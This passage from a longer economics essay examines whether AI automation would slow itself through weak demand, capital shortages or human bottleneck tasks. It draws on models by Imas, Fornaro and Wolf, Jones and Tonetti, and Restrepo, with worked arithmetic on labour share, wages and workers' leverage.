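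Imas doubts that this would happen, partly because the labour share would have to collapse. With these numbers, though, output shrinks as soon as the labour share drops below about 57%. The more extreme assumption is that people hardly want anything more, since baseline consumption rises by only 5% when prices fall by 30%. To keep output at 100, baseline consumption would have to double, or the owners would have to spend about 58 cents of each dollar instead of 20. Imas points out that people have kept finding new things to want, from air conditioning to video games, and that rich owners might pay a lot for, say, a longer life.

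The result also depends on the assumption that nobody invests what the owners save. Normally, when people save more, interest rates fall, and firms borrow the money to build things. Imas therefore adds investment in a second version, starting at 15% of output. To keep output at 100 after the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed 50% of output. Even China at the height of its building boom invested a little less than half of its output. If interest rates can't fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37, and the stock of machines and buildings shrinks by a similar proportion.

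Imas thinks governments would intervene long before then, with more social insurance, shorter working weeks or a public fund that pays dividends to everyone. Imas concludes that weak demand could well hold growth back but probably wouldn't make it negative.

The slump doesn't bring the jobs back in either version. The labour share falls because AI arrives, and later changes in output cannot raise it. In the second version, firms stop building machines, but they have too few customers to need extra workers.

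### A slump or a boom, depending on the central bank

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) model a lasting slump caused by a much smaller change than the near-total replacement of labour that Citadel argued would be necessary. Their model builds on Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. AI raises the share of tasks that machines can do from 40% to 43%, and capital's share of income also rises by three percentage points. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners of capital value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer.

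Suppose output starts at 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. Automation then raises the owners' share to 43%, and the central bank keeps the inflation-adjusted interest rate unchanged. Workers spend everything they earn, so the owners' income equals what the owners themselves consume and invest, which stays at 40 because the interest rate hasn't changed. Since that 40 is now 43% of output, output falls to 93. Workers' income falls from 60 to 53, and many of them lose their jobs. With everyone employed and enough new machines, the same technology would have raised output to 110.

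In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the slump doesn't slow automation. They assume that machines are always cheaper than people at any task machines can do, so firms automate as much as the technology allows. Unemployment pushes wages down, but unlike in the *AI Layoff Trap* extension, this doesn't reduce automation. Firms' costs and prices fall along with wages, so a wage buys as much as before and people don't become cheaper relative to machines.

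If the central bank instead cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, the slump turns into a boom, with investment rising first. Workers' consumption drops at the start, because their share of income has shrunk and output has barely grown, but it ends up higher than before AI.

Central banks would face two difficulties in keeping everyone employed. First, firms need fewer people for the same output, so they will employ everyone only if real wages fall for a while. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the central bank may have to accept inflation above its target. Second, demand weakens after the investment boom, and the interest rate that would keep everyone employed may be below zero. Central banks can't cut rates much below zero, because people would hold cash instead. Output then stays below what the economy could produce.

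Fornaro and Wolf therefore recommend employment subsidies, in which the government pays part of the wage bill and taxes owners to fund it. Cutting taxes on labour has the same effect. Subsidies make workers cheaper for firms, which holds prices down, and they give more income to the people most likely to spend it.

In the model, the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate, so it only leads them to employ more people in the tasks that machines can't do. A subsidy large enough to make people cheaper than machines would slow automation directly, but it would cost more as machines got cheaper. It would also give people more leverage than a payment to everyone would, because people with subsidised jobs could still withhold their work. How much leverage they had would depend on how much their employers would still need them once the subsidy ended.

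Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and they chose their numbers for illustration. Still, their model makes it hard to count on lost demand to slow automation. In the model, firms keep automating whether a good policy response prevents a slump or the lack of any response allows one.

### When people save too little

Imas worries that owners save too much, as do Fornaro and Wolf. In "Robots Are Us", a paper by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and two colleagues, the economy shrinks because people save too little. In its model, people work when young, save for old age, and spend everything before they die. Young people either write code or provide personal services, which the paper calls prayers. Code and physical capital together produce everything else.

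When code begins to last longer, programmers do well at first, because their work keeps its value, and everyone's wages and savings rise. But old code accumulates, and new programmers have to compete with it. Kotlikoff's *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* gives the example of chess, where nobody has needed a better program to beat people since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Programmers' pay falls, they move into personal services, and pay falls there too. Young people on low wages save little, and when the old have spent their savings, the economy has less capital than before.

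Imas reports one simulation in which people save a fifth of their wages. National income first rises by 7.8% and later settles 4.2% below its starting point. By then, wages are 25% lower and the capital stock 65% lower. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to notice and build up capital themselves.

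A lack of capital limits output here, but again it doesn't restore anyone's old job, because the code still exists and there is more of it than ever. As Imas observes, the two kinds of model also suggest different remedies. A shortage of demand suggests giving money to people who will spend it, while a shortage of capital suggests giving it to people who will save it.

### Machines that build machines

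This debate rests on the older question of whether production has to end in something people consume. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, a Ukrainian economist working in the Russian Empire, argued around 1900 that it doesn't. He thought an economy could keep growing by using machines to make more machines, even while people consumed less and less. In *Theoretical Foundations of Marxism* (1905), he imagined an economy where machines have replaced every worker but one, who sets them all in motion, and capital still keeps growing.

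The arithmetic works. Suppose an economy has 100 machines that never wear out. Each year, a machine can either bake one unit of bread or build half of a new machine.

| Year | Machines | Baking bread | Building machines | New machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 110 | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 130 | 60 | 70 | 35 |

Bread production falls by a quarter in two years, while the economy's capacity grows by 30%. Everything sells as long as the owners want exactly as many new machines as the machine builders produce. Tugan-Baranovsky thought crises came from getting such proportions wrong, not from people consuming too little.

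Critics asked why the owners would want the machines. In 1902, Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist of the time, had objected to an earlier version of the argument on the grounds that production ultimately serves human consumption. Rosa Luxemburg took the objection further in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She argued that a factory owner expands only if someone will buy the additional output, and she thought that building machines merely to build more machines was circular. She concluded that capitalism could keep growing only by finding customers outside the capitalist economy, such as peasants and colonies.

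Kautsky and Luxemburg were right that Tugan-Baranovsky's argument requires owners to have a motive for building machines, but there are motives other than consumption. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, owners like being rich. The economy still slumps when the interest rate stays fixed, because owners build machines only in proportion to the sales they expect. For Tugan-Baranovsky's economy to grow, owners would have to accept lower and lower returns or have some other use for the machines. States have such uses, as when the United States converted factories to war production in 1942.

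Owners' consumption could also replace much of workers' consumption. By Citrini's figure, a tenth of earners already account for about half of consumer spending. This suggests that the economy depends less on mass consumption than it appears to, though it doesn't prove that owners alone could sustain it, because many of these earners still work for their income.

### AI systems as buyers

Citrini jokes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, but the memo also describes AI agents that shop all day. People who discuss AI's long-term effects disagree about whether machines could replace human customers altogether.

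An AI agent that orders someone's groceries adds nothing to demand, because it spends its owner's money. An AI system that runs a company and buys electricity and chips does add to demand, but someone has to expect the company to earn a return. If large companies put all their money into projects that would never earn a return, their lenders and shareholders would lose heavily, causing a financial crisis.

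The difficult case is an AI system with its own money and goals. Some argue that it wouldn't matter if such systems had no interest in films or restaurants. A billionaire who spends a fortune on rockets keeps as many engineers and suppliers in business as one who spends it on yachts. An AI system that spent its money on curing cancer or on building ever more computers could do the same.

This seems correct as a point about demand, provided that AI systems own assets, a possibility Kulveit raised, or have owners who let them spend freely. People would then lose their leverage as customers as well as workers.

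### The money behind the data centres

The AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026 shows on a small scale how spending on machines can replace spending on consumer goods. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025, though it was only about 4% of GDP. (Much of the equipment was imported, and imports subtract from GDP, so the net contribution was smaller.) In February 2026, Citadel put AI investment alone at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP. A week earlier, *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (Flight, 2026) had argued that this spending, together with tariffs and lower immigration, was more likely to push inflation up than down. A shortage of demand would normally push inflation down.

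The boom continued through the year. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93% of that revenue came from data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year.

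By Imas' numbers, moving a dollar from workers to owners reduces spending by 70 cents, so AI investment worth 2% of GDP would replace the consumption lost when the labour share falls by roughly three percentage points. That is the size of the shift in Fornaro and Wolf's example. The same investment would be nowhere near enough if the labour share collapsed to 5%.

The companies that build data centres expect firms and households to pay for AI services eventually, so this isn't yet Tugan-Baranovsky's economy. Investors can stop funding the data centres if they stop believing those customers will pay, and in the autumn of 2026 they became noticeably less confident. On 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index dropped 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares lost a quarter of their value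 over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

Citrini's memo also has the market peaking in October 2026, but otherwise has little in common with the actual fall. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, not to customers losing their jobs to AI.

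Share prices can also fall without investment falling. Nvidia published its record revenue twelve days after the November drop. But lower prices make it harder for companies to raise money and make shareholders feel poorer. Josh Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimates that if share prices fell by a quarter relative to earnings, American households would lose about $10 trillion. Households typically cut their spending by about two cents for each dollar they lose in shares, so spending would fall by about $200 billion. That is less than a third of Citadel's figure for AI investment, so a halt to that investment would do more damage. Krugman recalls that the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

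Such a halt would slow the growth of AI, perhaps by years. It would be less likely to make companies rehire people, because the data centres would still exist and their owners would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, surplus fibre-optic cable made internet traffic cheaper. Investors' loss of confidence would fully count as a brake only if displacement caused it, for example because displaced workers were buying less from AI companies' customers.

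## When the remaining human tasks limit growth: the Jones–Tonetti simulations

Firms' need for human workers might stop them from replacing people even if losing customers doesn't. As long as only people can do some essential work, that work limits how fast the rest of the economy can grow, and the people who do it become more valuable as everything else gets cheaper. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate how strong this effect has been in the United States since 1950 and simulate how strong it might be in the future. They conclude that it could hold back economic growth for decades. Judging by their figures, though, it might not hold back the replacement of people.

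### The Baumol effect

A string quartet needs four musicians, as it did in Beethoven's time, while a factory worker produces many times more than one did then. Concert promoters must still pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts have become expensive compared with manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol described this in the 1960s. Under the Baumol effect, or "cost disease", activities whose productivity grows slowly become relatively more expensive and take up a larger share of spending.

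Coey (2025) illustrates how the remaining tasks limit growth with an economy that makes only houses and computer code, where people want exactly one unit of code with each house. Suppose there are 100 workers, each of whom can make one unit of either. At first, 50 build houses and 50 write code. If coders become ten times as productive, about 9 of them can keep up with 91 builders, so output rises from 50 houses with code to about 91. Even if coders become infinitely productive, 100 workers can build only 100 houses, so output can at most double. Growth therefore falls toward zero even if coding productivity keeps rising rapidly.

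By the time output reaches 91, 41 of the 50 coders have lost their coding jobs. Growth slows in this economy because almost everyone has already left the work that machines improved, so the slowdown comes too late to prevent displacement.

Coey argues that low growth can hide great abundance. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so code counts for less as its price collapses. Similarly, artificial light became enormously cheaper, but most of the benefit never appeared in GDP.

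### Two tasks, one of them unlimited

In Coey's example, code can't replace any part of a house. Most models allow some replacement, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how much. When σ is below 1, doing more of one task makes up for a shortage of another only up to a point, so the scarce task becomes a weak link that limits total output. Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer user today has about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but isn't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

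Imagine a repair firm with two employees, one who diagnoses faults and one who fixes them. The two tasks have equal weight and σ is 0.5. If D is the amount of diagnosis and R the amount of repair, the firm's output is

Y = 2 ÷ (1/D + 1/R).

At first D and R are both 100, so output is 100 and each employee earns 50. Then AI takes over diagnosis and does more and more of it. This helps somewhat, because a repairer who knows exactly what is wrong wastes less time.

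| Diagnosis | Output | Income from diagnosis | Income from repair | Repair's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 200 | 133 | 44 | 89 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 182 | 17 | 165 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 198 | 2 | 196 | 99% |
| Unlimited | 200 | 0 | 200 | 100% |

Making diagnosis unlimited only doubles output. The repairer does the same work as before for four times the pay, and if the repairer stops working, the firm produces nothing.

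Now suppose robots learn to do repairs and raise total repair to 1,000, of which the human repairer still does 100. With unlimited diagnosis, output rises to 2,000. The repairer's share of income drops from 100% to 10%, and a walkout would cut the firm's output by a tenth instead of stopping it entirely. Both figures approach zero as the firm adds robots. The repairer's wage might not fall, depending on what robots cost, but the firm no longer needs the repairer.

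The same arithmetic works for whole economies. If the tasks that receive a fraction s of all income become unlimited, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so at σ = 0.5 unlimited software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also consider unlimited cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, GDP would rise by a little under a fifth. At σ = 0.5 it would rise by half, and at σ = 0.75 it would more than triple.

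The evidence for a low σ is reasonably good, at least for past machines. Computers' share of business income has fallen from about 4.3% at the height of the dot-com boom to about 3.0% now, even though computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour also usually find an elasticity below 1.

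### Seventy years of automation

No statistics record which tasks machines have taken over and when, so Jones and Tonetti estimated this using OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, they used it to list at least 100 tasks that were essential in 1950 and still are, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In an average year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

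Jones and Tonetti then compare this with total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and more capital don't explain. It grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. They divide that growth as follows:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and miscellaneous gains such as higher quality. From official data, Jones and Tonetti calculate that labour became 2.3% more effective each year. But as machines take over tasks, people move into the remaining ones, so each of those gets more labour. At σ = 0.3, this alone should have made labour about 1.7 ÷ 0.7 = 2.4% more effective each year, which leaves roughly −0.1% for the baseline. Almost all productivity growth must then have come from machines improving faster than people, by about 3.6 percentage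 points a year. With an average capital share of 35%, productivity growth is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year.

People barely improved. As an illustration, Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today would probably not be much better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer.

They then imagine that automation stopped in 1950. Machines would have kept improving at the tasks they already did, but they couldn't have taken over new ones. What they produced would have become so cheap that capital's share of income, which was actually 42% in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero. Further improvements would have been worth very little, as with code in Coey's economy. By this calculation, 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

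That figure is uncertain. It drops to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. If Deep Research overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' advantage shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti don't estimate the lost growth. The calculation also assumes that inventors would have improved machines just as quickly without new tasks for them to do.

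The estimates behind the 87% figure matter more for disempowerment than the figure itself. The share of tasks done by people fell from 67% to 19% over seventy years, while average income grew at its usual rate of about 2% a year. If these estimates are even roughly right, people were displaced from tasks quickly even though weak links kept growth slow. But labour kept most of its share of income, which fell only from 65% to 58% in the same data.

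### Slow growth or an explosion

The simulations of the future add research to the model. Part of the economy's output pays for research, which produces ideas that improve machines. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. The remaining human tasks are weak links that slow it down, because people improve at them by only 0.5% a year.

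In the slow version, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been without the acceleration.

In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they outpaced people by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth begins at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In reality, some physical limit would intervene first. These figures are preliminary. In Charles Jones' slides from May 2026, growth in the fast version climbs to 13% instead of just under 10%.

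Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. Roughly,

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output.

With total output growing at 3% a year, the slow version gives (0.5 + 1.7 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or just under 1, and the fast one gives (0.5 + 4 ÷ 0.7) ÷ 3, or about 2. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if the result is below 1 and accelerates without limit if it is above 1. By this formula, an automation rate of 1.8% instead of 1.7% would be enough to put the slow version above 1. The difference would hardly show for decades, but the slow version therefore offers little assurance about the longer run. Even with Φ at 0.95, the value in the full simulation, growth would very gradually approach 19% a year.

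### What happens to the labour share

Jones and Tonetti don't know whether machines will ever do the last few human tasks, so they simulate three possibilities.

| The last human tasks | Labour share in the long run | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| People always keep 3% of tasks | Approaches 100% | Falls to about 0.5% |
| People's share of tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero | Stays around 63% | Keeps rising for a very long time |
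| Machines eventually do everything | Falls to zero | Explodes |

The growth rates in the last column are for the slow version, where the paths remain indistinguishable for about 75 years. During that time, no one could tell from GDP alone whether people were on the way to receiving all of the economy's income or none of it.

The labour share stays at 63% in the middle case because two effects offset each other. Better machines make their own products cheaper, which lowers capital's share, while automating more tasks raises it. The result resembles the stable labour share in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but here no new tasks for people appear, so people earn their 63% from fewer and fewer kinds of work. Workers in the model can switch tasks easily because each can do every remaining task equally well and earns the same wage. Switching would be harder for real workers, such as a translator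 who had to become an electrician.

Cheap labour slows automation in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, but in Jones and Tonetti's the remaining human work gets more expensive, so firms gain more by automating it. In the repair firm, replacing the repairer would save 50 at first and 200 after diagnosis becomes unlimited. If full automation is possible, it happens once wages have risen enough to make machines cheaper than people at every task.

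Weak links therefore slow displacement only indirectly, by limiting the output that funds research. Their more direct effect is to increase both the pay of people who are hard to replace and the profit from inventing ways to replace them.

### When cheaper machines raise wages

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that workers should hope AI is far better than they are at whatever it takes over. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), he points out that 80–90% of American workers farmed in the 18th century and fewer than 2% do now. Income per worker has nevertheless grown about 25-fold, and labour still receives about two-thirds of national income. Harvesting machines cut the farm price of corn to about 10 cents a pound, but a one-pound bag of corn chips costs $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, packaging, shops and other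 steps that still need a lot of labour.

This depends on the machines being much cheaper than people, as the repair firm shows. If AI only matches the human diagnostician, output stays at 100, the AI's owner receives 50, and the workers' combined income falls from 100 to 50. If the AI does twice as much diagnosis as the human did, the workers receive 89, still less than before. Their income returns to 100 when the AI does about 2.4 times as much, and reaches 165 at ten times as much. The repairer receives all of that unless the diagnostician learns to do repairs.

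In Jones and Tonetti's model, switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches as soon as the machine costs no more than the person. The gains come later, as the machine improves. Workers could therefore lose before they gain, and how long they lose would depend on how fast the machines improved. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, projects that the labour share will fall and then rise as AI that interprets images spreads to firms with 60% of American employment by 2035. Benjamin Jones thinks AI will probably cut costs considerably wherever it can do a task, since computers are fast and electricity is cheaper than wages.

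He still warns that the transition can cause hardship, especially if workers are displaced quickly and have no other work to move to. He accepts that full automation would reduce labour's share of income to almost nothing, but doubts that it will come soon.

The same reasoning applies within a single job. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more, than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training them. Charles Jones explains that radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating three-quarters of their tasks can raise their wages. Uber drivers are in a worse position because a self-driving car does the whole job.

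### Bottlenecks that aren't people

The arithmetic would be the same if the weak link were not a person. If the repair firm used only robots and couldn't get enough electricity, unlimited diagnosis would still only double its output, but the income would go to the owner of the power station. Jones and Tonetti's model has only capital and labour, with no electricity or land, so by definition people do any task that machines can't.

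*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, makes this objection, arguing that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Bayesian Investor expects energy and similar constraints to limit growth after about 2030. The blog Conversable Economist, which is more sympathetic to Charles Jones, also lists land and natural resources among the things that AI won't create. These limits might slow growth as much as limits on human labour do, but they would give leverage to landlords and energy companies.

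Bayesian Investor also doubts that past automation rates apply to AI. Unlike a combine harvester, recent AI systems can often use what they learn in one task to help with others. The historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, barely reflect this ability. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical people at general physical work by around 2030, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

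The forecast about robots has the weakest support. It relies on extrapolating from progress at computer tasks to physical ones, on some promising dexterity research, and on the view that ordinary engineering can solve the remaining hardware problems. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep doing some tasks for at least several more decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will do better than people at any of these tasks that economic growth depends on.

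A task that machines can't do limits output only if buyers insist on having it. Bayesian Investor remarks that Elon Musk's businesses could expand without anyone caring for dementia patients. Care is a weak link in an economy where households do most of the buying, but it wouldn't limit output in Tugan-Baranovsky's economy of machines that build machines. People's bargaining power as workers therefore depends partly on how much of the buying they do.

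Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a new idea in Jones and Tonetti's model improves machines at every task by the same proportion, whereas real inventors would aim at the bottlenecks, where improvements earn the most. The model also has no separate way for AI to speed up AI research, and no "digital workers" that firms could add as quickly as they could pay for them. Changing any of these would shorten the time that human tasks limit growth. Coey concedes that such changes are much easier to propose than to model. He also suggests that workers might benefit if people and machines did the bottleneck tasks together. Better machines would then make people more productive at those tasks, and growth could speed up without replacing anyone.

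### What AI could and couldn't do in late 2026

Results in mathematics support the critics. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best AI score on the hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Solving benchmark problems is different from doing a job, but a historical automation rate of 1.7% of remaining tasks a year is a poor guide to change this fast.

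AI also solved problems that nobody had solved before. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. That version was ready one day after the models found the proof, so nobody had to wait for human referees to check it.

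In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which had been an open problem for decades. They credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model and described their own remaining work as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had argued in September that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding (*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 2026). They may be right about the purpose of mathematics, but a company can use a faster algorithm without anyone understanding why it works, so human understanding is a weak link only for people who want to understand the result.

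In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models ordinary office tasks from its own staff's work. None, however, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

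This fits the weak-link account well. The models were excellent at parts of the work, but Epoch still needed its staff for the rest. Much of the rest was judgement about what is worth doing or reporting, which Charles Jones expects people to keep contributing for some time. But the test covered only one small research organisation in one month, and it did not include physical work. It is good evidence that people were still the weak link in late 2026, but we can infer little from it about how long they will remain so.

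### Who benefits from being scarce

Charles Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may hasten its dangers, because damage to one link can do great harm. Someone who used AI to hack the financial system could stop much other activity. A strike also works by stopping one link. Before AI, either employee of the repair firm could have shut the firm down by walking out. Afterwards only the repairer could, and the diagnostician had no leverage left, although the workers as a group were earning more than ever.

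Most people could therefore lose much of their influence even if the labour share stays high. Charles Jones' slides from February 2026 describe "talented people" as the scarce input. If the last human tasks require rare talent, a small group could receive most of the income from work and hold nearly all the leverage. Its members might use that leverage mainly for themselves. If the last tasks are more like nursing or plumbing, which many people can learn, leverage would be spread much more widely.

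It would also tend to end suddenly. The repairer's share of the firm's income rises to 99% and then 100% as diagnosis improves, then drops to 10% once robots do most of the repairs. Repairers who judged their position by their pay would think it was improving every year until the robots arrived.

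## Wages when machines can do all work: Restrepo's model

The repairer's pay kept rising as long as no machine could do repairs. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist and Acemoglu's co-author on the task model, works out what people would earn once machines could do every kind of work. He finds that people would still have paid work and might earn more on average than before AI. But their share of total income would fall towards zero, and output would hardly drop if they stopped working.

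### Two premises

Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning that some finite amount of compute can do any work people do, though the amount may be so large that using it would be wasteful. For physical work, AI systems control machines, and "compute" then includes the energy they need. Restrepo counts even therapy as replaceable, doubting that people would still insist on a human therapist if an AI one matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired.

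The other premise is that total compute grows without limit. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ now, and cites a speculative estimate that it could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸.

In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question both premises. They find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. They add, though, that growth without people only requires AI to do some set of tasks that can make output grow without limit, not every task. An economy could therefore leave sport to people and still not need their work for growth.

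### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a type of work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work does too, or when one more unit of it becomes infinitely valuable. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food, maintaining infrastructure, science and national defence. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, literature, hospitality and customer support as examples, and suspects that academic economics is another.

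In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin restate this in terms of the elasticity of substitution (σ), treating tasks as bottlenecks when σ is 1 or less. Restrepo's definition is broader. It makes all work a bottleneck in most standard models, because at any fixed σ, even a high one, the value of one more unit of scarce work rises without limit as everything else becomes plentiful.

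AI eventually does every bottleneck task, either alone or alongside people, so only supplementary work can stay entirely human. If only people did a bottleneck task, either output would stop growing or the price of that work would rise until it became profitable to use compute for it.

### From a product to a sum

The repair firm shows what this does to wages. Its diagnostician and repairer each do 100 units of work and at first earn 50 each. Suppose AI needs 1 unit of compute for a diagnosis and 4 for a repair. Once the firm has enough compute to use some for each task, and divides it in the best way, its output is

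output = 2/9 × (compute + 500).

The 500 is the number of units of compute that the two employees save the firm. The diagnostician saves 100 and the repairer saves 400. The firm can use the saved compute wherever it adds most to output. One more unit of compute adds 2/9 to output if the firm spends a third of it on diagnosis and the rest on repair.

The two employees' contributions no longer depend on each other. Each adds a fixed amount, however large the firm becomes. In Restrepo's general version, when all work is a bottleneck,

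Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to replace everyone, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. Supplementary work that remains human adds a separate term, which is always smaller than what the compute needed to replace it would produce.

An employer can pay a wage W or use α units of compute, each of which could produce A elsewhere. If W were higher than A × α, the employer would use compute, so A × α is the most a worker can earn. That limit is 2/9 × 400, or about 89, for the repairer and about 22 for the diagnostician.

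People who do bottleneck work earn exactly the ceiling, while people who do supplementary work done only by humans earn less. According to Restrepo, so many people already do this supplementary work that their wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile.

More efficient AI doesn't necessarily lower the ceiling on wages. If AI needed half as much compute for both tasks, each employee would save half as much compute, but each unit of compute would produce twice as much, so pay wouldn't change. A worker's pay falls if AI becomes more efficient at their job faster than at other jobs. If a repair took 1 unit of compute instead of 4, the repairer's pay would drop from 89 to 50.

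### The limit on the labour share

The model counts people as extra compute, so the labour share can't exceed H ÷ (Q + H), where H is the compute needed to replace everyone and Q is the compute machines supply. If replacing each of the world's 8 billion people takes 10¹⁶ operations per second, the low estimate for a brain, then H is 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second.

| Total compute (operations per second) | Highest possible labour share, 10¹⁶ per person | Highest possible labour share, 10¹⁸ per person |
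|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 99.999% | Almost 100% |
| 10²⁷ | 7.4% | 89% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.8% |

At 10²¹ operations per second, the limit is irrelevant, because all the world's computers would replace only 100,000 people. But the 10²¹ figure is out of date. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100, a common AI chip, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total was roughly 1.5 × 10²², enough to replace 1.5 million people.

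Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would match the computing power of 8 billion people in late 2033 and reach 10²⁷ operations per second in 2036. But the stock in January 2026 already needed over 10 gigawatts of power. At the same efficiency, 10²⁷ operations per second would take more than 600 terawatts, about thirty times the world's total energy use, so chips would have to become far more efficient first.

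The compute per person is the weakest number here. It should be the compute an AI system needs to do a person's work, which may have little to do with how much computing a brain does. If AI needed only 10¹⁴ operations per second, the limit at 10²⁷ would be 0.08% instead of 7.4%.

Benzell, who co-wrote "Robots Are Us", sees a more than 90% chance that the labour share will fall very far within a century of AGI, perhaps to between 5% and 20%. He puts the chance that it falls below 1% at less than 10%, partly because he doubts that AI can provide every service.

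### Why average pay can rise

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. Suppose a representative 1% of workers moved to a valley without AI and worked as people used to. The valley would produce as much as those workers earned before AI, while the rest of the economy would lose what they earn now. If they earned less now than before AI, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they can't be earning less than before AI. In the repair firm, total pay rises from 100 to 111.

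In Kulveit's illustration, human work pays one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage. In Restrepo's model, average pay could fall that far in money terms only if prices fell at least as far. People in general would be unable to live on their wages only if something besides compute and skill were scarce.

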